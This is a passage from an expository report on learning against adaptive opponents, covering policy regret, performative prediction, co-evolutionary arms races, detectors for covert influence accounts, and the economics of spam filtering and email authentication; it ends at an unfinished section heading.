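More orderly opponents allow faster learning. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies contests with a hidden state that changes as both sides act, such as a network whose defender sees only some of what an intruder does. The paper proves that an algorithm can achieve policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants, and that no algorithm can improve on √T. The algorithm again holds its policy fixed, this time within epochs that may last up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes. It discards the first m − 1 episodes of each epoch, while the opponent adjusts, and uses the rest to improve a model of both the game and the opponent. Because the maximum epoch length doubles each time, a million episodes need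 only about 20 scheduled policy changes.

The learner picks each policy by its most optimistic plausible estimate, so on a fixed schedule it could keep a bad policy for a fixed share of all the episodes. After every episode, the algorithm therefore tests whether the data still fit the model behind the current policy, and ends the epoch early if they do not. The paper also extends the guarantee to opponents whose memory never ends but fades geometrically.

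These results require more than limits on the opponent's memory. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that in games with changing states, learning can take an impractical number of episodes even against an opponent with no memory, if its behaviour varies arbitrarily from one episode to the next. An opponent that always follows the same rule may still be too hard to learn. With two actions, five states and ten steps, there are 2⁵⁰ simple policies, or about a million billion. If the learner can't use the opponent's response to one policy to predict its response to another, it can only try them one by one. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and Arora's 2026 paper makes an assumption of the same kind.

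This may be reasonable for a large population of spammers, some of whom will give up at each small increase in strictness. It is less plausible for one well-organised group, which may ignore several small changes and then switch to a completely different method.

### Retraining that settles in the wrong place

Most operators don't run Hedge. They retrain a model on recent data, deploy it, and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed this practice for models that influence the data they later learn from. If θ stands for a model's parameters, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying it, and ℓ(Z; θ) its loss on a case Z. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself:

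θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the deployed one brings about:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

In the second formula, the data stay fixed while θ varies. Retraining works the same way, so retraining a stable model returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε sets how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome. With squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, while the optimum is 0.333. The loss is 0.1875 at the stable point and 0.1833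 at the optimum, where the predictions are slightly too extreme but make the coin more predictable.

The gap is small here but much larger in the strict and lenient example. Lenient looks better by 0.1 on data from strict rounds, so the first retraining switches to it. It still looks better by 0.1 on data from lenient rounds, so every later retraining keeps it. Being lenient is therefore performatively stable, but it loses 0.7 a round, while being strict is performatively optimal and loses only 0.2. Like external regret, retraining compares policies on attacks that only one of them provoked, so it misses how the opponent would react to the other.

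Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how much a change in the data changes the slope of the loss. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the condition fails, retraining may not converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so retraining cycles between 1 and 0 forever. They also prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to ε. This bound is small if people barely react to the model, but large for a determined opponent, who reacts strongly.

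Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge even when opponents react strongly. Suppose spammers abandon whatever the filter scores as suspicious, so that the average outcome is a fixed signal minus three times the model's prediction. If the model starts at zero, ordinary retraining gives predictions of 1, −2, 7 and −20 times the signal, and the swings keep growing. With a penalty on large predictions, weighted at 6 in Hardt's formula, the multiples are instead 0.143, 0.082, 0.108 and 0.097, and they settle at 0.1. The model then learns the signal's direction but understates its size.

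Two retrainings are also enough to measure the reaction. In this example, the second change in the model is −3/7 of the first, and multiplying by 7 (one plus the penalty weight) recovers the −3. The operator can then calculate the stable point of ordinary retraining and move straight to it. The calculation fails if the signal or the reaction changes in unknown ways between rounds, and opponents can easily cause such changes. Even when the calculation works, the stable point may not be a good one.

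Finding the optimum requires either experiments or a model of the opponent. An operator can see how people react to a policy only by deploying it, or perhaps something close to it. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a bandit method that uses results from each deployed model to rule out other models without trying them. Its total regret over T deployments can grow like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is roughly the number of parameters that matter. With ten such parameters, halving the bound on average regret would take about 4,000 times as many deployments.

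The same review describes a choice between "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every update, and "lazy" deployment, which gathers more data first. Greedy deployment does well when people react weakly to the model, but lazy deployment converges faster when they react strongly. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that deploying too eagerly can shift the data so much that it hampers convergence. This is another reason to keep a policy fixed, though an operator at war may not have time to do so.

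Strategic classification is the main attempt to model the opponent instead. An institution publishes a classifier, and each person changes their features to get a better decision, as long as the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader's best strategy is the performatively optimal classifier.

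For instance, suppose a spammer gains 3 from each delivered message and loses 1 for each point that disguising a message takes off its suspicion score. If the filter blocks scores above 6, the spammer can profitably disguise any blocked message that scores less than 9. To stop a message that scores 8, the operator must set the threshold below 5, even if no spam has ever arrived with a score between 5 and 6. The filter then also blocks wanted mail in that range.

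Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review several criticisms of this approach. The standard version assumes that people know the classifier completely, calculate perfectly and all behave the same way. It therefore predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not occur. If even a small fraction of people do not act strategically, stable points may disappear. The best classifiers under these assumptions also place a heavier burden on the people they classify than those that follow from a broad range of other assumptions. An operator who prepares for a perfectly calculating opponent may therefore be much stricter than the real opponent requires.

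### How much limited opponents help

Real opponents have limits, which is a good reason not to treat the worst case in the negative results as a forecast. The impossibility proof assumes an opponent who never forgets the first round, and the attack on EXP3 assumes one who knows the learner's probabilities. In practice, spammers have budgets, criminal groups break up, and few attackers keep a record of everything a filter has ever done.

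But an opponent with little money can still have a long memory, because records of what worked are easy to keep and share. The hidden passages of harmless prose that Barracuda found in 2026 were a trick from the days of word-scoring filters. Different people may have revived it, but to the operator they amount to one opponent with a long memory. New attackers also bring new methods, so the opposition's response rule may change even if each attacker's memory is short. Mini-batching allows for losses that change over time, but the faster √T guarantees require a fixed response rule.

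The opponent's memory must also be short compared with the time available. For EXP3 with mini-batches, the leading term of Arora, Dekel and Tewari's bound is (m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3). With two settings, one round a day and an opponent who remembers a week, this is larger than T, the greatest regret possible, for almost 5,000 days, so the bound guarantees nothing for more than 13 years. An operator who knew the opponent's memory and chose the batch length accordingly would have a meaningful bound after about 520 days. Learners can do much better than their guarantees. An operator facing the attackers in the strict and lenient example could learn the right answer from two batches, but would have no proof that the opponent was that simple.

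Even a perfect result would depend on what the operator counts as a loss. In the strict and lenient example, strictness adds 0.1 to the loss each round because it blocks harmless cases. Suppose the true figure is 0.7, but the operator records only 0.1 because bystanders rarely complain. Always being strict then actually loses 0.8 a round, compared with 0.7 for always being lenient, but a learner with no policy regret on the recorded losses would still choose to be strict.

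## Three meanings of progress against an opponent

An update that lowers a system's losses does so against its current opponents, who may soon behave differently. Researchers in artificial evolution met this problem in the 1990s, when many tried to improve programs by competitive co-evolution, in which two populations of programs play against each other and the best players in each produce slightly altered copies, so each population adapts to the other. Many researchers expected an arms race that would make both sides steadily better. Often no arms race appeared, and the reasons were hard to find, partly because few people had defined "better".

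Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that one competitor can be better than another only relative to some set of opponents. He distinguishes three kinds of progress:

- **Local progress:** new versions do better than old ones against the current opponents.
- **Historical progress:** new versions do better against all the opponents met so far.
- **Global progress:** new versions do better against all possible opponents.

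Selection directly produces only local progress. An operator can enforce historical progress by keeping past opponents and testing every new version against them. Global progress is usually what the operator wants, but nobody can measure it unless the possible opponents are few enough to test against them all.

The comparison also needs a rule for combining results against different opponents. The usual rule is to average the scores, and under it historical progress can be a global loss. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and the operator has met two of them. Filter A stops one of those two and five of the eight unknown kinds, while filter B stops both known kinds and none of the others. Replacing A with B raises the number of known kinds stopped from one to two but lowers the total from six to two.

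Miconi reports a proof by Sevan Ficici that, under the average-score rule, even perfect historical progress does not guarantee global progress. Some other rules do guarantee it if every past opponent is kept, but they are awkward to use. One is Pareto dominance, under which a competitor is better only if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. In some of Ficici and Pollack's experiments, over 75 percent of the candidates were not dominated by any other.

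### Winning every round and getting nowhere

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can make local progress without making either of the other two kinds. Suppose a defender plays Rock and an attacker plays Paper. The defender switches to Scissors and wins, so the attacker switches to Rock. The defender answers with Paper, the attacker with Scissors, and the defender with Rock. Each of the defender's three updates turned a certain loss into a certain win, but the defender is back at Rock. If a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5, every version scores 1.5 out of 3 against the full set of moves, so the defender has made no historical or global progress.

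The safest strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability, because no opponent can beat that on average. But against an attacker who always plays Paper, this strategy scores 0.5 on average and Scissors scores 1, so selection favours Scissors.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, simulated this with two populations of 20 players that evolved against each other for 256 generations. Each player had its own probabilities of choosing the three moves. A full cycle took about 40 generations, and more mutation or stronger selection generally shortened it. If deployed systems behave the same way, faster updating could simply bring old tactics back sooner. Hiding harmless prose in spam, a trick that returned in 2026, fits this pattern, although a single return does not establish a cycle.

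### Four failures and their signs

Cycling is one of several failures that Watson and Pollack studied in 2001 with simple number games. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) uses a version of the simplest game, in which each player has a number and the higher number wins. The number is the count of ones in a string of 100 bits, all of which start at zero. Each player meets a sample of five opponents, and selection depends only on the results of those contests. When mutation was equally likely to write a one or a zero, both populations reached 100, whereas mutation alone would have left them at about 50.

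The game can also go wrong through disengagement, when one side wins so thoroughly that its opponents' results no longer differ. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock made the game easier for the attackers by having their mutations write a one 75 percent of the time. In a typical run, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again between 250 and 500. During these periods every attacker beat every defender, so all attackers had the same perfect score and all defenders had zero. With no score differences to select on, the attackers got worse while still winning every game, and the number of ones fell back towards 75 in attackers and 50 in defenders, the levels that mutation alone would produce.

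In terms of the Price equation, fitness no longer varies, so its covariance with every trait is zero and only transmission can change a trait's average. Disengagement therefore shows up as a set of versions with identical results. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge measure disengagement as the gap between the two populations' average scores, which is 0 when they are evenly matched and 1 when one side always wins. An operator might see four filters that all miss the same campaign, or four that all catch everything. In the second case, although it looks like success, an engineer could remove a useful feature from one of the filters without visibly changing its catch rate.

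Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to reward attackers for losing occasionally. If x is an attacker's score relative to the best attacker's, its fitness becomes

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ².

With λ = 0.75, an attacker that wins three quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best has only 0.89. When the researchers introduced this rule at generation 250 of the same run, the second separation did not occur. An operator could use such a rule in red teaming or simulation, but a live spammer has no reason to win less often than it can.

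Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, suggest a remedy that an operator can use alone. They compare members of one population by how badly each loses to a common opponent, instead of recording only wins and losses. A mail provider could record the suspicion score each filter gave a message that all of them let through.

Cycling appears in the number game once each player has two numbers. Suppose the number on which two players differ least decides the contest, and three players have the pairs (2, 9), (7, 7) and (4, 5). The first beats the second by 9 to 7, the second beats the third by 7 to 5, and the third beats the first by 4 to 2. The players cannot be ranked, even though both of the second player's numbers are higher than the third's. Cycling is visible when abandoned tactics return, and when new versions lose to opponents their predecessors could beat.

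If the largest difference decides instead, a system can over-specialise, adapting to the quirks of its current opponents and losing more general abilities. Suppose the current opponents all have pairs near (50, 20). A defender can beat them by raising its first number to 80, and nothing prevents its second from drifting down to 10. A crude newcomer with (10, 90) then wins, because the players differ by 80 on the second number and only 70 on the first. The sign of over-specialisation is a good record against familiar opponents combined with a bad loss to a simple but unfamiliar one.

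In a mediocre stable state, both sides stop improving because they are so well adapted to each other that no small change helps either one. Funes, Sklar and colleagues, in *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, found an example while training programs to play Tron, a game in which two motorcycles leave solid walls behind them and the first to crash loses. Programs that trained only against each other often settled into "live and let live", in which each drew the tightest possible spiral as far from the other as it could get. Flat results, often with many draws, are a sign of this state, especially if an outsider can beat both sides. The operator in the previous section who kept returning to the lenient setting was in a similar position, because retraining on the available data never favoured a change.

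According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, cycling is more likely when superiority is circular, over-specialisation when success has several dimensions, and disengagement when the contest is easier for one side. Most of the contests in this report have all three features. Spamming, for instance, is easier than filtering, because a spammer needs only one message to get through while a filter has to deal with all of them.

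### Testing against past opponents

One test for historical progress is to play each version against the opponents of earlier versions. In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed displaying the results in a plot of "current individual against ancestral opponents", or CIAO plot. After a run, the experimenter plays the best player of each generation against the best opponent of that generation and every earlier one, then shades a grid according to the scores. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradation, with the largest victories against the oldest opponents. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands, because each new player's results alternate between wins and losses as its opponents come from further back.

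Real plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in published work, of which eight showed progress, four showed none and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. Their simulations show that random drift can also produce the tartan pattern, which some researchers had read as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend checking what the players did, for example by marking every generation in which the best player in a population mostly chose Rock.

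In *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano made both kinds of check in simulations of two small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, and the prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. Each robot met the best opponents of the ten previous generations. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 steps; otherwise the prey scored 1. To measure progress, they then played the best robot of every generation against the best opponent of every generation, including later ones.

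Averaged over ten runs, neither side improved. The robots' behaviour showed why:

| Behaviour | Works against |
|---|---|
| Predator chases | Prey that keeps still |
| Prey moves fast | Predator that chases |
| Predator waits | Prey that moves fast |
| Prey keeps still | Predator that waits |

In the best run, the prey started moving fast in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. Prey also evolved a mixed strategy of circling slowly until they sensed the predator and then fleeing. This strategy worked fairly well against both kinds of predator, but prey eventually abandoned it for whichever pure strategy worked better against the predators of the time. Testing against ten generations of opponents did not prevent this, because a tactic could go unused for longer than that.

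In 1997 Rosin and Belew had proposed a "hall of fame", an archive that keeps the best player of every generation as a permanent test opponent. Nolfi and Floreano repeated their runs with ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations, and this time performance against the full set of champions rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of tactics as before but kept and refined them instead of switching.

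The archive's drawback is that it gives recent opponents less weight. By generation 100, a random draw of ten past champions contains on average only one from the last ten generations. Miconi and Channon call this ossification, since selection becomes tailored to the history of one run. They also report that in some of Nolfi and Floreano's more complex settings, robots trained without the archive beat those trained with it more often than the reverse. The archive-trained robots had made more historical progress, since they were better at beating their own ancestors' opponents, but they did worse against opponents from outside that history.

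Nolfi and Floreano also reduced cycling without an archive. When they gave the prey a camera with a wide field of view, both sides improved over the generations, although the predators in the best run declined during the last 20 generations. They argue that prey with poor sensors could refine a tactic only so far before having to switch, while prey with better sensors could keep improving the same tactic. A spam filter that uses only the words of a message may be limited in a similar way, and evidence about the sender might let it improve without abandoning what it has learned.

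*Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* (Miconi and Channon) recommends testing for something closer to global progress by playing the champions of separate runs against each other. These champions are unfamiliar to each other because each run has its own history. But they are only a sample of the possible opponents, and runs that start under the same rules may share the same weaknesses.

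A mail provider can test its filter on an archive of old spam, but this is a weaker test than running the filter against the past spammers themselves, because stored messages cannot react to it. External regret has the same limitation.

### Programs that played Tron against the public

Funes and colleagues tried to escape the spirals in their Tron programs by having them play humans. In 1997 they put the game on a website, where each visitor played against a program chosen at random from a population of 100. The programs had much less information than the humans. They could sense only the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and couldn't tell where the opponent was heading.

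A generation ended when every new program had played at least ten games and every older one at least five. The server then replaced the ten worst programs with ten from a second population of 1,000. This second population had been evolving in the background against a training set of 25 programs, including the 15 most successful against people. The background process could play 25,000 games in about an hour, whereas the website collected a few hundred a day.

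Visitors differed greatly in skill, so a program's win rate depended partly on whom it happened to meet. The researchers therefore scored program r by comparing each person h's losses to it with that person's losses in general:

fitness(r) = Σₕ [lost(h, r)/played(h, r) − lost(h)/played(h)] × (1 − e^(−played(h)/10)).

Suppose someone loses 20 percent of all games but half of those against a particular program. The difference is 0.3 in the program's favour. The last factor gives this difference a weight of 0.63 if the person has played ten games in all, but less than 0.1 if the person has played only one.

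After two months and 22,494 games, the programs had won 33 percent overall, and their win rate had risen from about 28 to 35 percent. This rise understated their progress because the people were learning too. The programs won 67 percent of people's first games, 52 percent of their second and 44 percent of their tenth. One visitor also distorted the record by playing so many games that the win rate visibly dipped.

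To separate the programs' progress from the visitors' learning, Funes and colleagues looked only at the first ten games of each person who had played at least ten, so early and late arrivals had the same range of experience with the site. On these games, the programs' win rate rose from about 40 to nearly 64 percent, a much larger improvement than the raw figures showed. The method assumes that later visitors were about as good at the game on arrival as earlier ones. If the stronger players came first, some of the increase would reflect weaker opponents. The method also leaves out anyone who gave up before the tenth game.

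The success of individual programs is harder to judge. The leading program won 74 percent of its 54 games, while the best survivor from the first generation had won 35 percent of 288. The researchers expected the leader's win rate to fall as people adapted to it, and some of its lead may have been luck, since it was selected for having the highest win rate among programs with few games. Funes later found that the fitness score had overrated an important group of programs. A paired-comparison method, which estimates each player's strength from who beat whom, was better at choosing the top players.

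*Evolving Agents Without Human Intervention* describes a control experiment that tested whether human opponents were necessary. Programs that evolved only against each other stopped improving after about 100 generations. Their performance against a fixed training set and their estimated strength against people then drifted. Funes concludes that the programs were exploring strategies that only partly overlapped with the ones people used. Human opponents tested the programs in ways that playing each other could not, however many games they played.

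### Training on one opponent or several

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, November 2026) measured what a detector loses by training against only one kind of adaptive opponent. Tian and Rizoiu built detectors for accounts that governments run covertly to influence public debate. They used records of 20 campaigns that Twitter had exposed, and simulated new accounts that could adapt. Each simulated account, or agent, chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. A language model then writes the text. The detector reads the account's history one post at a time and decides whether to flag the account, pass it or wait for more posts.

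Tian and Rizoiu trained agents from three starting points. Some agents had learned to copy the behaviour of real campaigns, some had also learned to attract reactions from readers, and others had already trained against a fixed detector. From each starting point, agents were trained to evade detection, attract reactions, or both. Including a control that only copied real campaigns, there were ten contests, each with its own detector. In the full method, a single detector then trained on the agents from all ten, beginning with the easiest to catch and adding harder ones.

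For the main test, the researchers froze four detectors and trained new agents for 100 rounds to evade each one. The table gives the share of these agents that each detector missed at the end.

| Detector's training | Copied real campaigns | Had learned to attract reactions | Had practised evasion | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One kind of agent (practised evasion) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
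| All ten kinds, random order | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| All ten kinds, easiest first | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Training against one adaptive opponent helped, since the second detector did better than the first in every column. But it missed 31 percent of new attackers that started the same way as its training opponent, and 64 percent of those that started by copying real campaigns. An operator who tested it only on the familiar kind would have seen little difference between it and the third detector, which missed 34 percent of them, a gap within the variation between runs. The third detector's worst miss rate was much lower, at 37 percent.

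This second detector had also trained with an archive similar to a hall of fame, since both sides in each contest trained partly against stored behaviour from earlier rounds. The archive held many versions of one opponent but none of the others, so it could protect against forgetting without preparing the detector for a different kind of attacker. The same would apply to a company that stored years of attacks from a single criminal group.

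The order of training also mattered. The last two detectors in the table trained on the same ten kinds of agent, but starting with the easiest reduced the worst case from 37 to 23 percent. Disengagement is a plausible explanation, because an untrained detector that fails against every difficult agent gets little information about how to improve. On real campaigns by governments absent from the training data, a detector trained on the hardest agents first also did worse than one trained on them in random order.

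The four detectors wrongly flagged between 10 and 13 percent of ordinary accounts, and the full method had the lowest rate. The difference is small, but it shows that the full method did not reduce misses simply by being stricter. A false-alarm rate of 10 percent would still be very high on a platform where nearly all accounts are genuine.

Tian and Rizoiu also show how a detector's results can improve without any change in the detector. Agents trained only to attract reactions learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, as Twitter's exposed campaigns had done. A frozen detector's performance against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92 (1 is perfect). An operator watching only that score might have credited the detector's last update, although the opponents had become easier to recognise while pursuing a different goal.

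The new attackers could vary only emotion, type of post and timing. They stopped after 100 rounds and began from the same three starts that the full method had seen in training. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker with an entirely new approach. To measure that, an operator would have to hold out whole families of attacks from training. The real campaigns from unfamiliar governments provide a partial check. On these, the full method scored 0.81 on F₁, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.62 for the detector trained on archived campaigns alone. However, those accounts had posted years earlier and could not react to either detector.

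## Spam filtering and signals that are costly to fake

A spammer can change almost anything about a message, but some changes cost the spammer far more than others. Dalvi and colleagues built their 2004 game around this difference.

### The spammer's costs and the filter's reply

In the game, the spammer gains a fixed amount from each message that gets through and bears a cost for every feature they change. That cost may be money spent, or sales lost because a heavily disguised advertisement persuades fewer people. The operator gains from correct decisions and loses from errors.

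The filter uses naive Bayes, a standard method that treats features as independent. For each feature, it divides the share of spam that has the feature by the share of wanted mail that has it, then multiplies the results into a single score. Suppose it looks at three features:

| Feature | Share of spam | Share of wanted mail | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "pills" | 80% | 10% | 3 |
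| Lacks "meeting" | 80% | 40% | 1 |
| Comes from a suspicious address | 90% | 5% | 15 |

Suppose also that half of all mail is spam, and that the operator gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each miss, and loses 10 for each false alarm. Blocking a message is then the better choice if its score exceeds (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5.

A message with all three features scores 8 × 2 × 18 = 288, so the filter blocks it. The spammer, who gains 20 from a delivered message, looks for the cheapest disguise. Replacing "pills" alone lowers the score to 8, and adding "meeting" alone lowers it to 48, but neither is enough. Doing both lowers it to 1.3 and costs 4, while switching to a clean address lowers it to 1.7 and costs 15. The spammer therefore makes both word changes and keeps 16 of the 20. With thousands of features this search is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues give an algorithm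 that solves it to any desired precision.

The operator can run the same calculation in advance. For each possible message, the improved filter adds up all the spam that the spammer would have turned into that message. In the example, all spam from suspicious addresses ends up with "meeting" and without "pills". Such messages make up 900 of every 1,000 spam messages but 27 of every 1,000 wanted ones, so their score rises to 33 and the filter blocks them. The filter also stops blocking messages from those addresses that contain "pills", because a calculating spammer no longer sends any. A spammer who goes back to the original wording will therefore get through.

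Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter designed to anticipate the attack missed 93 and raised no false alarms, compared with two for the ordinary filter. The improved filter did worse when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words, missing 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

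The contest did not settle over many rounds. Spammers filled their messages with innocent words, which then became signs of spam, so spammers stopped using them and the words became innocent again. The filter's results alternated between two values, a short cycle like the one the predator and prey robots went through.

These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer knows the filter, including the probabilities it assigns to each word. They also assume that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to anticipate the attack, whereas in strategic classification the spammer responds to the final filter. Dalvi and colleagues concede that full knowledge is unlikely in practice but think each side could make a rough guess.

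In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed an attacker who lacks full knowledge of the filter but can send test messages to an account behind it and see which ones arrive. For filters that add up a weight for each word, they proved that a manageable number of tests is enough to find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes are equally hard to make. They then attacked filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attack failed to get started in 16 percent of runs against one type of filter and 28 percent against another. In more than half of the remaining runs, the disguise needed at most 17 percent more changes than the minimum. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words.

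A spammer can evade a filter without fully knowing how it works, but has to test it to learn enough. An operator can make this harder by limiting tests, or by changing the filter before the spammer can use the results. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained.

### Why filters come to rely on the sender

In the three-feature example, the spammer can keep switching between wordings as the filter adapts, and never pays more than 4 a message. The operator could instead ignore the words and block everything from suspicious addresses. This rule catches 900 of every 1,000 spam messages, whatever they contain. The spammer can evade it only by using a clean address, which costs 15 and reduces the profit on each delivered message from 16 to 5. But the rule also blocks 50 of every 1,000 wanted messages, compared with 23 for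 the first filter and 27 for the second.

Filters can shift from relying on words to relying on addresses without anyone planning it. If the operator keeps whichever versions do best over many rounds, versions that rely on words will keep losing their advantage, while those that rely on addresses will keep theirs for longer. The filter comes to depend on whatever is hard for the spammer to change, which may not be what makes a message unwanted. An address becomes suspicious because of what people sent from it earlier, so the filter may block a new message that the recipient wants. These extra false alarms do little to slow the shift because they rarely count toward the score.

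If words lose their value in this way, a filter trained on one year's spam should do worse on later years. Fawcett wrote in 2004 that nobody had yet studied such drift in detail. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained filters on spam from individual years between 2000 and 2016 and tested them on the other years. The filter from 2000 quickly lost accuracy after 2001, but those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate throughout.

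The test has two weaknesses. There was much less spam from 2000 to learn from, which may explain the decline of the filter trained on it. The wanted mail also came entirely from the emails of about 150 people at the energy company Enron, so a later filter could have scored well just by telling Enron's old business mail from anything newer. In 2000 and 2001 the strongest signs of spam included "Viagra", "free" and "money", whereas by 2015 and 2016 they included character encodings and Russian domain names. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda suggests that the encodings may have stood out partly because Enron's mail did not use them.

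Text-message filters showed a clearer decline with age. *SpamDam* (2024) trained filters on spam that people had reported on Twitter and Weibo. Filters trained on messages up to 2012 or 2015 caught a much smaller share of spam from 2018 onwards, while those trained on more recent messages declined less. Neither study separates spammers' reactions to filters from ordinary changes in what they were selling.

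Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda also simulated the reactions, using a version of Dalvi and colleagues' game with random costs. A filter that retrained on all the disguised spam from earlier rounds did best when the spammer removed suspicious words. A filter that retrained only on undisguised spam gradually got worse, even though it received more data each round.

### From addresses to banks

A signal that is expensive to fake can also become cheap to fake. Once mail providers began to block addresses with a bad record, spammers turned to botnets, and a rental market for them developed. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) put the price of a thousand hijacked computers at about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia, so a clean address cost at most about 20 cents. Domain names cost less than a dollar each in bulk.

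Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know what spammers could not easily replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and traced the domain names and servers behind sites that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. They also placed more than 100 orders to find out who processed the payments.

One domain name registrar had handled almost 40 percent of the domains, but spammers could easily move to another. They had far fewer banks to choose from. The 76 purchases with usable payment records went through only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled over 95 percent of the trade when weighted by spam volume. Replacing a bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no provider that would open an account in under five days. In another four months of ordering, they saw only one new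 bank.

The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, probably faster than sellers could find new banks. A seller's bank was useful because it was hard to replace, even though it is weaker evidence than an address of whether a reader wants a message and most filters could not observe it.

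### What mail providers now require

Mail providers have made it harder to send mail under someone else's name. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75 percent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

In February 2024 Gmail introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. They must use three systems:

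- **SPF:** a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- **DKIM:** a cryptographic signature on each message.
- **DMARC:** a check that the sender's visible address matches the authenticated domain, with a policy for messages that fail.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* require only SPF or DKIM from smaller senders. Bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, keep the share of messages users report as spam below 0.1 percent, and never let it reach 0.3 percent. Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Microsoft has enforced similar rules for Outlook since April 2025, according to the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*.

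The published results mostly measure compliance. In *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65 percent drop. That figure doesn't measure spam, because a spammer can register a cheap domain and authenticate it like anyone else. Spam still made up about 45 percent of world email in 2025.

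Authentication therefore helps by tying each message to a name with a record, not by being a costly signal in itself. A spammer who can't borrow a good reputation has to either steal an account that already has one or build their own, which takes time and mail that people don't report.

The cost of changing words, by contrast, has fallen. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports a study by Barracuda and two universities in which language models wrote 51 percent of spam. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), these emails were more formal than human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, and attackers appeared to be testing different wordings to see which got past defences. Filters can no longer rely on clumsy English to identify spam, and in the three-feature example the cost of changing both words would fall from 4 to almost nothing.

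Asaf Cidon, a professor at Columbia University, told Shein that this wasn't a concern as long as AI-generated spam remained text-based. His view is more plausible if filters already rely mostly on evidence other than the text. But easily generated text also affects readers, who can't check a sender's reputation as a mail provider can. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and automatically wrote each of them a tailored email. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, and personalization added very little to the cost. Personal details were weak evidence of a genuine sender when a person had to spend time finding them, but they are now easy to fake too.

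### Who pays for costly signals

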